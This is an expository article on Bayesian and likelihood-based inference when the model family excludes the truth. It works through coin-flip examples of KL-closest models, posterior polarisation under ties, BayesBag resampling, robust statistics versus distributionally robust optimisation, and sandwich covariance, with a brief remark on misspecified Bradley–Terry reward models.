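# Bayesian and robust estimation when the model family excludes the truth, and what it means for learned reward models

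## What does it mean for the assumed model family to exclude the truth?

A statistical model is a mathematical description of how data arise, usually with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are set by fitting the model to data. A model is *misspecified* when no setting of its parameters reproduces the process that generated the data. Most models in use are misspecified to some degree, because their builders leave out causes and treat curved relationships as straight lines. *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) traces the study of the consequences to the statistician David Cox's 1961 and 1962 papers, and credits Halbert White with working it out systematically from 1980 on. It also quotes Cox, who was impatient with the slogan that all models are wrong: "The very word model implies simplification and idealization."

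Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, with each flip independent of the rest. That probability distribution is the truth, or data-generating process, written $P_0$. The learner doesn't know $P_0$, but has a record of flips and a model family, which is the set of distributions under consideration, each with its own value of a parameter θ (here, the chance of heads). If the family includes every θ from 0 to 1, it contains the truth, at θ = 0.6. If the learner assumes the coin lands heads either 50% or 80% of the time, the family is {0.5, 0.8}, which excludes the truth. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) defines a family as correctly specified if the data come from one of its members, and misspecified otherwise.

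The likelihood of θ is the probability that member θ assigns to the observed flips. For a particular sequence of ten flips with six heads, the likelihood is θ⁶(1−θ)⁴. Maximum likelihood estimation picks the θ that maximizes this probability. In the full family, that θ is the share of heads observed, 0.6.

A Bayesian learner starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the family that expresses what the learner believed before seeing any flips. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior weight of each θ by its likelihood and rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior. *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) shows that, for coins, the posterior mean under the standard family of priors is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed share of heads. With a flat prior and six heads in ten flips, the posterior mean is 7/12, or 0.583. With 600 heads in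 1,000 flips, it is 0.5998, and the prior has almost no effect.

An estimator is consistent when it converges to a stated target as data grow without limit. Both methods are consistent for 0.6 in the full family, but they can't be in the family {0.5, 0.8}. With equal prior weight on the two members, the posterior puts 70% on the fair coin after ten flips with six heads, and 99.98% after 100 flips with 60 heads. The learner is then practically certain of something false. Which false value it settles on depends on what else is in the family. If a 20% coin replaces the fair one, the posterior goes to the 80% coin instead, an example that *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) uses.

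### Log loss and KL divergence

Estimation settles on the fair coin rather than the 80% coin because the fair coin gives a long run of flips a higher likelihood. Its chance of heads is also closer to the true 60%, but the closest coin doesn't always have the highest likelihood. Suppose the true chance of heads were 95% and the family held only an 85% coin and a double-headed one. The double-headed coin is closer, but it can't land tails, so the first tail rules it out.

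Likelihood compares models by their log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a model gave to what happened. The 50% model has a log loss of 0.693 on every flip. The 80% model has a lower loss on heads, at 0.223, but a much higher one on tails, at 1.609. Since the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the 80% model's expected loss is 0.6 × 0.223 + 0.4 × 1.609 = 0.778 per flip. The log-likelihood of a record is minus the sum of its log losses, so maximising likelihood is the same as minimising average log loss.

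The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares a model's log loss with the loss that the truth itself would incur:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_0 \,\|\, P_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\log P_0 - \log P_\theta] = \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[-\log P_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[-\log P_0]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{P_0}$ means the average under the truth. The first term on the right is the model's expected log loss. The second doesn't contain θ, so changing θ changes the KL divergence and the expected log loss by the same amount, and the same θ minimises both. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Kelly, Warne and colleagues, 2025) gives the same derivation for models of any kind.

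| Model's chance of heads | Expected log loss per flip | KL divergence from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (the truth) | 0.673 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.020 |
| 80% | 0.778 | 0.105 |

Even someone who knows the coin's true probabilities has an average loss of 0.673 per flip, because the coin is random. The KL divergence is the avoidable part of the loss. It is never negative, and it is zero only when model and truth agree. Swapping the model and the truth can change its value, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. If the truth were 80% and the model 60%, it would be 0.092 rather than 0.105.

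The KL-closest model is the member of the family with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, and statisticians call its parameter the pseudo-true value. In the table, the 80% model's divergence is about 0.0845 per flip larger than the 50% model's. Over 100 flips the difference adds up to 8.45, which gives odds of $e^{8.45}$, or roughly 4,700 to 1, in favor of the 50% model. This is the 99.98% above. The posterior also concentrates around the KL-closest model in families much more general than two coins, though the conditions for this need some care.

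A learner can estimate a model's expected log loss by averaging over data. Estimating the KL divergence also requires the entropy of the true distribution, which is 0.673 in the coin example. This entropy is easy to estimate for a coin but very hard for medical records or written text. So a learner can often find the closest member of a family without finding out how close it is.

### How a family can be wrong

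The textbook model family for coin flips, in which every flip has the same chance of heads, is wrong for real coins. *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) reports 350,757 flips by 48 people. The coins landed heads 50.0% of the time, but they landed on the side that had started facing up 50.8% of the time, close to the 51% that a physical model of wobbling coins had predicted. Because the family omits the starting side, its best member, a 50% chance of heads, is right on average but gives the wrong odds to anyone who can see the coin before the flip.

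The flips in the same experiment were also not independent. To simplify the recording, people started each flip from the side the coin had last landed on, so one head made another slightly more likely. No value of θ in a family of independent flips can represent this dependence.

The flippers also differed from one another, with individual same-side rates from 48.7% to 60.1%. Bartoš and colleagues first ran a test that treated everybody as identical. Under that test, the data were 1.76 × 10¹⁷ times more probable if coins favour their starting side than if they don't. When they allowed people and coins to differ, the ratio was 2,359, which is their headline figure. That is still strong evidence, but the ratio is nearly fourteen orders of magnitude smaller.

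Two further kinds of error, a wrong functional form and a wrong noise shape, can occur only in a model with an input. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson, 2026) uses the logit model, a standard tool for yes-or-no outcomes such as whether a customer buys at a given price. The model assumes that the answer is yes when a linear function of the input exceeds a random threshold, which follows a bell-shaped distribution called the logistic. The functional form is wrong if the true function of the input is curved. Even if the function is linear, the noise shape is wrong if the threshold follows some other distribution. An analyst who sees only that the fit is poor may not know which error to fix.

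Andrews and colleagues also list behavioural assumptions, such as that people maximise utility. These matter for reward models, which are functions that score a language model's responses. Developers fit them by minimising log loss on people's choices between pairs of responses. The usual family, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that a single score per response lies behind all the choices. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) warn in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that real choices may not fit this model. The fit converges whether or not they do, as *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out, which leaves open what the learned scores represent when they don't.

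More data doesn't fix any of this, as the example of a wrong functional form shows. Suppose y equals x² exactly, with no noise, and we fit a straight line by least squares. The best slope is 1 if the x values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 3 if they are spread evenly between 1 and 2, because a parabola has no single slope. A million more points between 0 and 1 would bring the estimate closer to 1, but the line would still fail to match the curve. Buja and colleagues make the general point that when the true relationship is nonlinear, the slope a linear regression converges to depends on how the inputs are distributed.

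When the model family excludes the truth, a fitted model can be wrong both because the learner hasn't yet found the best member of the family and because even the best member differs from the truth. More data reduces only the first error. Bayes' rule multiplies prior weight by likelihood, so a distribution with zero prior weight keeps zero weight however much data the learner sees. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* states that if the truth lies at a positive distance from the family and the prior puts all its weight on the family, the posterior does too, and so cannot be consistent for the truth. A poor prior that hasn't ruled out the truth is a milder problem because, as Jewson notes, its influence fades as the sample grows.

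More data can still help somebody notice that the model family excludes the truth. Assuming no same-side bias adds about 0.00012 to the log loss per flip, which is too small to notice in a hundred flips. Over 350,757 flips it adds up to about 42, which is why the first test gave such an enormous figure. But a person had to think of recording the starting side and comparing the old family with a wider one, because updating within the old family would never have revealed the bias.

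Kelly and colleagues recommend simulating data from the fitted model, checking whether the simulations reproduce the important features of the real data, and expanding the model where they don't. They also caution against adding complexity indiscriminately, because it can obscure what the model was meant to show. Jewson doubts that even very complex models avoid misspecification entirely.

### Two meanings of "robust"

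People who worry that their model is wrong often use methods called "robust". These methods address two quite different problems, which Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) distinguish by when they occur in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*.

In the older sense, the problem is in the data. Suppose someone measures ten coins, each 24 mm across, and types one result as 240. The mean jumps to 45.6 mm, while the median stays at 24. The median is an outlier-resistant estimator, meaning that a small share of arbitrary data can move it only a little. In the classic formal setting, from 1964, Peter Huber modelled observed data as a mixture of draws from the true distribution and draws from an arbitrary contaminating one. It is partly a matter of viewpoint whether the 240 is bad data or a real object that the model does not allow for, and Jewson deliberately avoids blaming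 either the data or the model.

In the other sense, the data may be clean, but the decision will be applied under a different distribution from the one that produced them. A gambler who trusts the 60% estimate expects to gain 0.20 per unit staked on heads at even money. If somebody else flips the coin tomorrow, and she is willing to assume only that the chance of heads is between 45% and 75%, her worst-case expected loss is 0.10 per unit, so on that basis she does better not to bet.

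This is distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). The review *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) defines it as choosing the decision with the best expected value under the worst distribution in an ambiguity set. For the gambler, that set is the range from 45% to 75%.

The same project can face both data contamination and distribution shift. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025), contamination first changes the true distribution into the one from which the learner draws its training sample, and a later shift produces the distribution on which the model has to perform.

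In Blanchet and colleagues' account, the outlier-resistant statistician works with data that are already contaminated, so she can be somewhat optimistic. She searches over both parameters and possible clean versions of the data for the combination that fits best, minimising the loss over both. Someone using distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) expects the harmful change to come later, and so chooses parameters that minimise the maximum loss over the distributions that might arise.

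The two kinds of method treat the mistyped coin very differently. An outlier-resistant method gives the 240 little or no influence. A common form of DRO lets an imaginary adversary reweight the observations, within a budget, to make the loss as large as possible, so it would add weight to a badly fitting point like the 240. One therefore needs to know which job a method does to understand what is meant by calling it robust. Neither job is the same as repairing a wrong model family. The median of ten measurements doesn't help if the quantity of interest was the coins' weight, and the gambler's caution protects her only if tomorrow's coin falls inside her range.

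## Where do Bayesian beliefs go when no model in the family is true?

With a true 60% coin and only a 50% coin and an 80% coin in the family, the posterior went to the KL-closest, the 50% coin. The law of large numbers explains why, and the argument works for any pair of models. By Bayes' rule, the log posterior odds between two members of a family, θ₁ and θ₂, are a sum with one term for the prior and one term for each observation:

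$$\log\frac{\Pi(\theta_1\mid X_1,\dots,X_n)}{\Pi(\theta_2\mid X_1,\dots,X_n)}=\log\frac{\Pi(\theta_1)}{\Pi(\theta_2)}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p_{\theta_1}(X_i)}{p_{\theta_2}(X_i)}$$

Suppose the observations are independent draws from the truth. Then every term in the sum on the right has the same average, and adding and subtracting $\log p_0$ shows what that average is:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\left[\log\frac{p_{\theta_1}(X)}{p_{\theta_2}(X)}\right]=\mathrm{KL}(P_0\,\|\,P_{\theta_2})-\mathrm{KL}(P_0\,\|\,P_{\theta_1})$$

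By the law of large numbers, the sum divided by n converges to this difference. So the log posterior odds grow like n times the gap between the two KL divergences, and the odds grow exponentially. This holds whether or not either model is true.

For the two coins, each head changes the log odds of the 50% coin by log(0.5/0.8) = −0.470, and each tail changes them by log(0.5/0.2) = +0.916. Heads are more common, but a tail counts for almost twice as much, so the average change is +0.0845 per toss, which is the difference between the two KL divergences. The prior only adds a constant to the log odds. If someone favours the 80% coin by 1,000 to 1, the log odds start at −6.9, and the expected change over about 82 tosses cancels that.

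After 100 tosses the log odds have a mean of 8.45 and a standard deviation of 6.8, so individual runs vary a good deal. About 9% of runs contain 67 heads or more, which puts the 80% coin ahead. About 2.5% contain 70 or more, which gives odds of at least 224 to 1 for the 80% coin. These reversals become rarer as n grows, because the mean grows in proportion to n and the standard deviation only in proportion to √n. After 1,000 tosses the chance that the 80% coin leads is roughly 1 in 20,000.

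### From two models to a whole family

With finitely many models and a unique closest one, the two-model argument is enough to show that the posterior converges to the closest model. Each rival's odds against it shrink exponentially, and because there are only finitely many rivals, their total odds shrink too. Most families are infinite, however, and under a continuous prior each single model has probability zero. Convergence then means that the posterior puts almost all its weight in any small neighbourhood of the closest model.

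Suppose a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads, but the learner assumes the chance is between 70% and 90%, with a flat prior over that range. The closest model in the family is 70%, at the lower edge of the range. After 1,000 tosses with 600 heads, about 95% of the posterior lies between 70% and 70.6%, so the learner's estimate is very precise but about ten percentage points too high.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, gave the early general result that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to a set of parameter values, which he called the asymptotic carrier. This set depends on the family, where the prior puts its weight, and the actual distribution of the data. It contains only the true parameter value when the model is correct, but can contain several values when the model is incorrect. Berk gave an example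 in which the posterior never settles into a fixed division of belief among them. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions for convergence to a single point, again without assuming a correct model. He found that exponential models, a class that includes the coin-flip and normal families, are well behaved under mild assumptions.

Halbert White proved the counterpart for maximum likelihood in 1982. The average log-likelihood of each θ converges to minus its expected log loss. If that convergence is uniform over the family and the expected log loss has a unique minimiser, the maximum likelihood estimate converges to that minimiser, which is called the pseudo-true value. Maximum likelihood therefore usually converges to the same false model as Bayesian updating, even though it uses no prior, and someone who distrusts the answer from one method gains little by switching to the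 other.

In *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart extended the theory to families that a finite list of parameters can't describe, such as all the curves a regression function might follow. They also worked out how fast the posterior concentrates. Their rough interpretation is that it approaches the closest model at the best rate possible if the family contained the truth. For ordinary finite-dimensional families, the distance shrinks like 1/√n. So a learner can't rely on slow concentration as a sign of misspecification.

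### What the convergence theorem requires

The theorem requires a closest model P* whose KL divergence from the truth is finite. If every model in the family gives tails probability zero but the real coin sometimes lands tails, every model's divergence from the truth is infinite, and after the first tail Bayes' rule would divide zero by zero. The basic version of the theorem also requires P* to be unique.

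In a convex family, meaning one that contains every mixture of its members, the model closest to the truth is always unique. A family of just a 25% coin and a 75% coin isn't convex. Adding all their mixtures gives every chance of heads from 25% to 75%, and for any true coin, exactly one coin in that range is closest.

The prior must also put some weight near P*, where a model counts as near if it predicts the actual data almost as well. Kleijn and van der Vaart define the neighbourhood of radius ε as

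$$B(\varepsilon)=\left\{P:\ \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\left[\log\frac{p^*}{p}\right]\le\varepsilon^2,\ \ \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\left[\left(\log\frac{p^*}{p}\right)^2\right]\le\varepsilon^2\right\}$$

The first inequality limits how much worse P's expected log loss is than P*'s, and the second limits how much the difference varies from one observation to the next. Convergence requires every such neighbourhood to have positive prior probability. Convergence at rate $\varepsilon_n$ requires that probability to be at least $e^{-Ln\varepsilon_n^2}$ for some constant L. If the learner in the example above had excluded every coin below 75%, the posterior would have converged to 75%.

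The remaining condition limits the family's complexity. A bad model can fit the data well by chance, and a family with enough bad models will usually contain one that does. For example, if a family includes every probability density with narrow spikes at arbitrary places, then some member will have spikes at exactly the observed points, whatever the data are. That member has a very high likelihood but predicts the next observation very badly.

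To control the luck of a single rival P, raise its likelihood ratio against P* to a power α between 0 and 1 and average under the truth. For independent data the average factorises, and Markov's inequality gives

$$\Pr\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(X_i)}{p^*(X_i)}\ge 1\right)\le\left(\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\left[\left(\frac{p(X)}{p^*(X)}\right)^{\alpha}\right]\right)^{n}$$

If the quantity in the large brackets is below 1, the probability on the left falls exponentially in n. With finitely many rivals, we multiply the bound by their number. With infinitely many, the proof covers the rivals with convex sets, and a bound of this kind holds throughout each set. The complexity condition requires that the number of sets not grow too fast with n.

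When the closest model, P*, is the truth, every α between 0 and 1 gives an average below 1 for a rival that differs from it, but when P* is false, some powers can fail. With the 80% coin as the rival and the false 50% coin as P*, α = 1/2 gives 0.6 × √1.6 + 0.4 × √0.4 = 1.012, so the bound grows with n and is useless. Lowering α to 0.19 gives 0.992, so the bound on the chance that the 80% coin leads is about 0.45 after 100 tosses and 0.0004 after 1,000. The actual chances are about 0.09 and 0.00005, so the bound is loose, but it does go to zero. As α shrinks towards 0, one minus the average becomes proportional to the gap in KL divergence, which is positive by the definition of P*. The difficulty in a large family is to find one power that works for all the rivals.

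The theorem can still apply to a complex family if the prior gives the family's most complex parts very little weight. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2015), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give a version in which the complexity limit does not apply to a part with prior probability below $e^{-n\Delta}$, for a large enough Δ. They wrote the paper partly to make the earlier results accessible, and they do not use the hypothesis tests that Kleijn and van der Vaart's proof relies on.

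All of this assumes independent observations from one distribution. Ramamoorthi and colleagues also made what they call a preliminary extension to independent observations whose distributions differ, as when an experimenter fixes the inputs in advance. For dependent data, such as a time series, they point to a 2009 paper by Shalizi. Judging from the two-model argument, a result for dependent data needs the average log-likelihood ratio to still settle to a long-run value.

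### Two ways to miss a unique closest model

Prior weight on models with nearly the lowest KL divergence does not guarantee convergence to P*. Ramamoorthi and colleagues give two counterexamples. Both work because KL divergence depends on a model's predictions only where the data fall.

In one example, the truth is uniform between 0 and 1, and the closest model in KL divergence is uniform between 0 and 2, so half its probability lies where no data fall. The prior puts its weight on a sequence of other models. Each spreads slightly less than half of its probability evenly between 0 and 1, and the rest between 1 and 1.5. Along the sequence, the share between 0 and 1 rises towards one half, so the KL divergence falls towards its minimum and every KL neighbourhood has positive prior probability. But none of these models comes near the closest one as a distribution, because they spread their probability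 above 1 differently. The prior therefore has no weight around the closest model, and the posterior can't converge to it.

The other counterexample is more troubling, because the prior does have weight around the closest model. That model is again uniform between 0 and 2, and the true distribution lies between 0 and 1, with observations concentrated extremely close to 1. Half of the prior goes to models that resemble the closest one but give probability zero to a gap just below 1. The other half goes to models numbered k = 3, 4, 5, .... Model k has uniform density 1/2 − 1/k between 0 and 1 and puts all its remaining probability on the point k.

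A single observation inside its gap eliminates a model of the first kind. After n observations, only those with a tiny gap remain, and their prior weight is less than about $e^{-n}$. Each observation multiplies the weight of model k, relative to the closest model, by 1 − 2/k. Even for k = 4 this factor is 1/2, so the weight shrinks more slowly than $e^{-n}$. The posterior therefore moves away from the neighbourhood of P* and towards numbered models with ever larger k, although they all differ from P* by a substantial fixed amount.

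The damage in both examples is limited to predictions about regions where no data fall. The posterior's expected log loss on data like those already seen still approaches the minimum. A forecaster who will only ever face such data loses nothing, while someone who reads off the model's structure, or applies it to new conditions, could go badly wrong. Compactness rules out both examples: if the family is compact in a suitable distance, Ramamoorthi and colleagues show that positive prior weight on every KL neighbourhood suffices. (Bayesian updating can also fail in its log loss, even with a unique closest model, and that failure needs a separate treatment.)

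### A false model that gets one thing right

Convergence to a false model can still give the right answer to a particular question. In regression, a learner might put a prior on the unknown curve and assume that measurement errors are normally distributed. Suppose the errors actually follow some other distribution, which has mean zero and is the same at every input. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that the posterior can still converge to the true curve, although the fitted error distribution remains wrong. This is because minimising log loss under normal errors amounts to minimising squared error, and the mean minimises squared error whatever the errors' distribution.

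The assumed error shape determines which feature of the data the learner recovers. Ramamoorthi and colleagues also treat quantile regression, where the analyst assumes that errors follow an asymmetric Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and tails of unequal length. Hardly anybody believes that real errors look like this. Analysts deliberately misspecify the errors this way because the distribution's log loss is smallest at a chosen quantile, so the posterior converges to, say, the true 90th-percentile curve. These guarantees require the set of candidate curves to include the true one, so they don't cover the previous section's example of a straight line fitted to a parabola.

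### What happens when two models tie

Now suppose the coin is fair and the learner considers only a 25% coin and a 75% coin, with equal prior weight. The two are equally far from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds of the 75% coin by 0.75/0.25 = 3, and each tail divides them by 3, so

$$\log(\text{odds of the 75\% coin})=(\text{heads}-\text{tails})\times\log 3$$

The difference between the numbers of heads and tails is a random walk with steps of +1 and −1 and no drift. Its typical distance from zero after n tosses grows like √n, and the odds are exponential in that distance, so belief does not stay near 50–50 even though the evidence is balanced on average.

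After 10,000 tosses the difference has a standard deviation of 100, and it is always even because the number of tosses is even. One coin has more than 99% of the belief when the odds exceed 99 to 1. A lead of 4 gives odds of only 3⁴ = 81 to 1, and a lead of 6 gives 729 to 1, so both coins fall short of 99% only when the difference is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4. Each of these values has a probability of about 2/(100√(2π)) = 0.008, for a total of 0.04. One coin therefore has over 99% of the belief about 96% of the time, and chance alone determines which. In half of all runs the odds exceed 10³² to 1.

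Before seeing any data, this learner averaged the two models and gave heads a probability of 50%, which is correct. After 10,000 tosses, its prediction is almost always close to 25% or 75%. The data have made its forecasts worse, raising the expected log loss per toss from 0.693 to 0.837.

The posterior also never settles. A driftless random walk returns to zero infinitely often, so belief keeps swinging between near-certainty in one coin and near-certainty in the other. The swings become rare, though. There is a 50% chance that the same coin stays favored from toss 5,000 to toss 10,000, and in that case someone watching only those tosses would have no reason to suspect a problem. Two people who each toss the coin 10,000 times have a 46% chance of ending up more than 99% sure of opposite conclusions.

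Yang and Zhu (2018), in *Bayesian selection of misspecified models is overconfident*, found that when competing models are equally wrong, Bayesian model selection on large data sets gives full support to one model and rejects the others. Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, proved a more general version. For two equally good models, the posterior probability of either converges in distribution to a variable that is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

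Their theorem requires that the log-likelihood ratio between the tied models vary from one observation to the next, so models that make identical predictions don't polarise. The tie is milder if one hypothesis is that the coin's chance of heads is below 50% and the other is that it is above 50%, with a flat prior over the whole range. Each hypothesis then contains coins arbitrarily close to fair. If the coin is fair, the posterior probability of "above 50%" still doesn't converge to one half, but over repeated experiments it is spread evenly between 0 and 1 rather than concentrated near the extremes.

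### Near-ties and evolutionary trees

Kleijn and van der Vaart treated ties only briefly. Their example was a family of normal distributions with no means between −1 and 1, applied to data with mean 0, and they called the situation somewhat artificial. Exact ties are probably rare, but near-ties are a more practical worry because a moderate sample isn't enough to distinguish them from exact ones.

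Suppose the coin's true chance of heads is 50.5%, which makes the 75% coin slightly the better model. The average lead of heads over tails after n tosses is n/100, and its standard deviation is about √n. After 100 tosses, the learner is over 99% sure of the worse model in about 27% of runs. This falls to 15% after 10,000 tosses and 2% after 40,000. The better model eventually wins, as the general theory requires, but Yang and Zhu make the general point that the method can be overconfident before it is reliable. Here, belief becomes extreme once the noise in the log odds reaches a few units, but it becomes reliable only once the average lead is large compared with the noise, which takes far more data.

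Biologists encountered this problem before there was a theory to explain it. An evolutionary tree is a hypothesis about which species branched off from which. Each candidate tree, combined with assumptions about how DNA changes, is a statistical model. Yang (2008) reported in *Empirical evaluation of a prior for Bayesian phylogenetic inference* that the Bayesian method often gives high posterior probabilities to trees that are clearly incorrect. He attributed this mainly to the size of molecular data sets and to how model selection behaves when several models are nearly equally right or nearly equally wrong.

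Some of the evidence compares posterior probabilities with bootstrap proportions. To bootstrap a data set, an analyst samples from it at random, with replacement, to make a new data set of the same size, then analyzes the new one, and repeats both steps many times. The bootstrap proportion of a group of species is the share of these repetitions in which the group appears. *Bayesian and maximum likelihood phylogenetic analyses of protein sequence data* (Mar, Harlow and Ragan, 2005) found that, on real protein data, posterior probabilities reached 100% where bootstrap proportions were around 80%. That gap doesn't show which number is nearer the truth, since a bootstrap proportion isn't the probability that a group is real.

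Bayesian analyses can confidently contradict each other. Huggins and Miller analysed mitochondrial DNA from 13 whale species and the hippopotamus under five models of how sequences evolve. For each model, they found the smallest set of trees holding 99% of the posterior probability. The simplest model's set had 0% overlap with the other models' sets, apart from one case of 0.2%. If two such sets share no tree, at least one of them excludes the right tree at 99% confidence. Splitting the genetic data into halves produced similar conflicts. Under the simplest model and the amino-acid model in particular, the results from each half and from the full data often had little or no overlap.

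### Averaging over resampled data

Huggins and Miller's remedy is BayesBag, an idea that biologists proposed in the early 2000s and that Peter Bühlmann later named. The analyst draws about 100 bootstrap data sets, computes the ordinary posterior on each, and averages the results. With B resampled data sets $x^*_{(1)},\dots,x^*_{(B)}$, each containing M observations, the bagged probability of model m is

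$$Q^*(m\mid x)\approx\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}Q(m\mid x^*_{(b)})$$

Suppose a fair coin has given 5,050 heads in 10,000 tosses, and the family again contains only the 25% and 75% coins. The lead is 100, so the ordinary posterior odds are 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷ to 1, in favour of the 75% coin. In a resampled record of the same size, the lead averages 100 with a standard deviation of 100. Heads are therefore ahead in about 84% of the resampled records and tails in the rest, and each resampled posterior is close to 1 or 0 accordingly. Their average is about 84%. Smaller resampled records give more cautious answers:

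| Method | Belief in the 75% coin |
|---|---|
| Ordinary posterior | more than 99.99% |
| BayesBag, M = 10,000 | 84% |
| BayesBag, M = 6,310 (10,000 to the power 0.95) | 79% |
| BayesBag, M = 1,000 (10,000 to the power 0.75) | 62% |

An ordinary Bayesian who allowed every chance of heads from 0 to 1 would also conclude from the same record that the probability that the coin favours heads is about 84%. In this example, resampling restores roughly the uncertainty that the two-coin family removed.

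Huggins and Miller prove that when two models tie and M equals the sample size, the bagged probability is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across repeated data sets. This is much better than a probability that always ends up near 0 or 1, but it is still above 90% or below 10% in a fifth of cases. If M grows more slowly than the sample size but faster than its square root, the bagged probability converges to one half.

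For near-ties, take a case where the average log odds favour the better model by two standard deviations. The ordinary posterior then overwhelmingly favours the worse model in about 1 experiment in 50. The chance that BayesBag gives the better model less than 10% is about 5 in 10,000 by the formula in Huggins and Miller's theorem. (Their text says 7 in 100,000, which doesn't seem to follow from the formula.)

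In another set of simulations, the outcome depended on the cube of feature 5, one of ten correlated features, while every candidate model was linear. When the models could use one feature, both the ordinary posterior and BayesBag settled on feature 5. When the models could use two, the pair 2 and 3 and the pair 7 and 8 tied exactly as the closest models, and neither included feature 5. On large data sets, the ordinary posterior concentrated on one pair or the other with equal probability. BayesBag with full-sized resamples divided its weight among the four features, and with smaller resamples it moved more of its weight to features 4, 5 and 6.

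On the whale data, every pair of evolutionary models had some overlap under BayesBag, typically 30% to 50%. Huggins and Miller checked whether BayesBag was spreading belief over a huge number of trees, which would also produce overlap. BayesBag's sets had between 3 and 15 trees in common, depending on the models and on M. The sets for all but the amino-acid model included both trees that the most flexible DNA model supported under ordinary updating.

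BayesBag is less confident than the ordinary posterior even when one model really is better. For the 60% coin with 60 heads in 100 tosses, the ordinary posterior gives the 50% coin a probability of 99.98% against the 80% coin, while BayesBag with M = 100 gives it about 89%. The 50% coin would come out ahead in 91% of fresh 100-toss runs, so BayesBag's figure describes fairly well how repeatable the result is. Huggins and Miller suggest setting M to the sample size raised to the power 0.95 by default, and to the power 0.75 where misspecification is severe and data are plentiful. They concede that the extra caution may be unavoidable if results are to be stable. The method also takes about 100 times as much computation, although the runs can proceed in parallel. Their theory covers only independent observations. *Reproducible Parameter Inference Using Bagged Posteriors* (2023) applies the same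 averaging to parameter estimates and predictions.

But resampling can't add a model to the family. In the fair-coin example both candidates are false, and BayesBag only stops the learner from becoming certain of one of them. If the learner added a 50% coin to the family, ordinary updating would raise its log odds relative to each of the others by about 0.14 per toss, or roughly 1,400 after 10,000 tosses.

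## How far can the posterior's stated uncertainty be trusted?

When a family has a unique closest model, the posterior usually concentrates near it as data accumulate. With finite data some error remains, and a Bayesian judges its likely size by the posterior's spread. The usual summary is a credible interval, a range that contains, say, 95% of the posterior probability. A frequentist judges the same interval by its coverage, the share of repeated data sets in which the interval contains the target. An interval with 95% coverage is a 95% confidence interval.

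If the family contains the truth, the two standards usually agree in large samples. This is a consequence of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. For a smooth family with finitely many parameters, and a prior with positive density around the true value θ₀, the theorem states that the posterior approaches a normal distribution:

$$\Pi(\theta\mid X_1,\dots,X_n)\;\approx\;N\!\left(\hat\theta,\ \tfrac{1}{n}I^{-1}\right)$$

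Here $\hat\theta$ is the maximum likelihood estimate and $I$ is the Fisher information, which measures how steeply the expected log loss rises as θ moves away from θ₀. Across repeated data sets, $\hat\theta$ varies around θ₀ with the same covariance as the posterior, so the posterior's spread matches the estimate's actual error. For example, if the family includes every chance of heads from 0 to 1, then after 600 heads in 1,000 tosses the 95% credible interval runs from about 57% to 63%. About 95% of intervals computed this way would contain the coin's true chance of heads.

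### The right centre and the wrong width

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved a version for families that exclude the truth. The posterior is still approximately normal and still centred on $\hat\theta$, which now estimates the KL-closest parameter θ*. But its width no longer matches the error of $\hat\theta$. To see why, we need two matrices:

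$$V=-\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\!\left[\frac{\partial^2\log p_\theta(X)}{\partial\theta\,\partial\theta^{\top}}\right]_{\theta=\theta^*},\qquad K=\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\!\left[s(X)s(X)^{\top}\right],\qquad s(X)=\left.\frac{\partial\log p_\theta(X)}{\partial\theta}\right|_{\theta=\theta^*}$$

V is the curvature of the KL divergence at its minimum. The vector s(X), called the score, gives the direction and strength with which one observation shifts the estimate, and K measures how much the scores vary between observations. The posterior's covariance is $V^{-1}/n$, which doesn't involve K. The estimate's error, however, is approximately $V^{-1}$ times the average score, so its covariance is

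$$\frac{1}{n}\,V^{-1}KV^{-1}.$$

The sandwich covariance, $V^{-1}KV^{-1}/n$, is named for the $K$ between the two $V^{-1}$ terms. If the model is correct, $K$ equals $V$, and the covariance reduces to $V^{-1}/n$.

Kleijn and van der Vaart illustrate the mismatch with a normal model whose variance is wrong. Suppose someone weighs an object n times and assumes that the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1 gram. The score for a measurement x is x − θ, so V = 1, while K is the errors' true variance, σ². The KL-closest θ is the object's true weight, provided the errors average zero. The 95% credible interval extends 1.96/√n on either side of the sample mean, but a valid confidence interval extends 1.96σ/√n.

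If the model assumes a variance of 1 but the true variance is 4, the 95% credible interval is half as wide as it should be and covers the true weight only 67% of the time. The interval is ±0.20 grams instead of ±0.39 with 100 weighings, and ±0.020 instead of ±0.039 with 10,000, so more data doesn't improve the coverage. If the true variance is 0.25, the interval is twice as wide as necessary and misses the true weight in about one in 11,000 data sets. Coverage can be arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, depending on the true variance.

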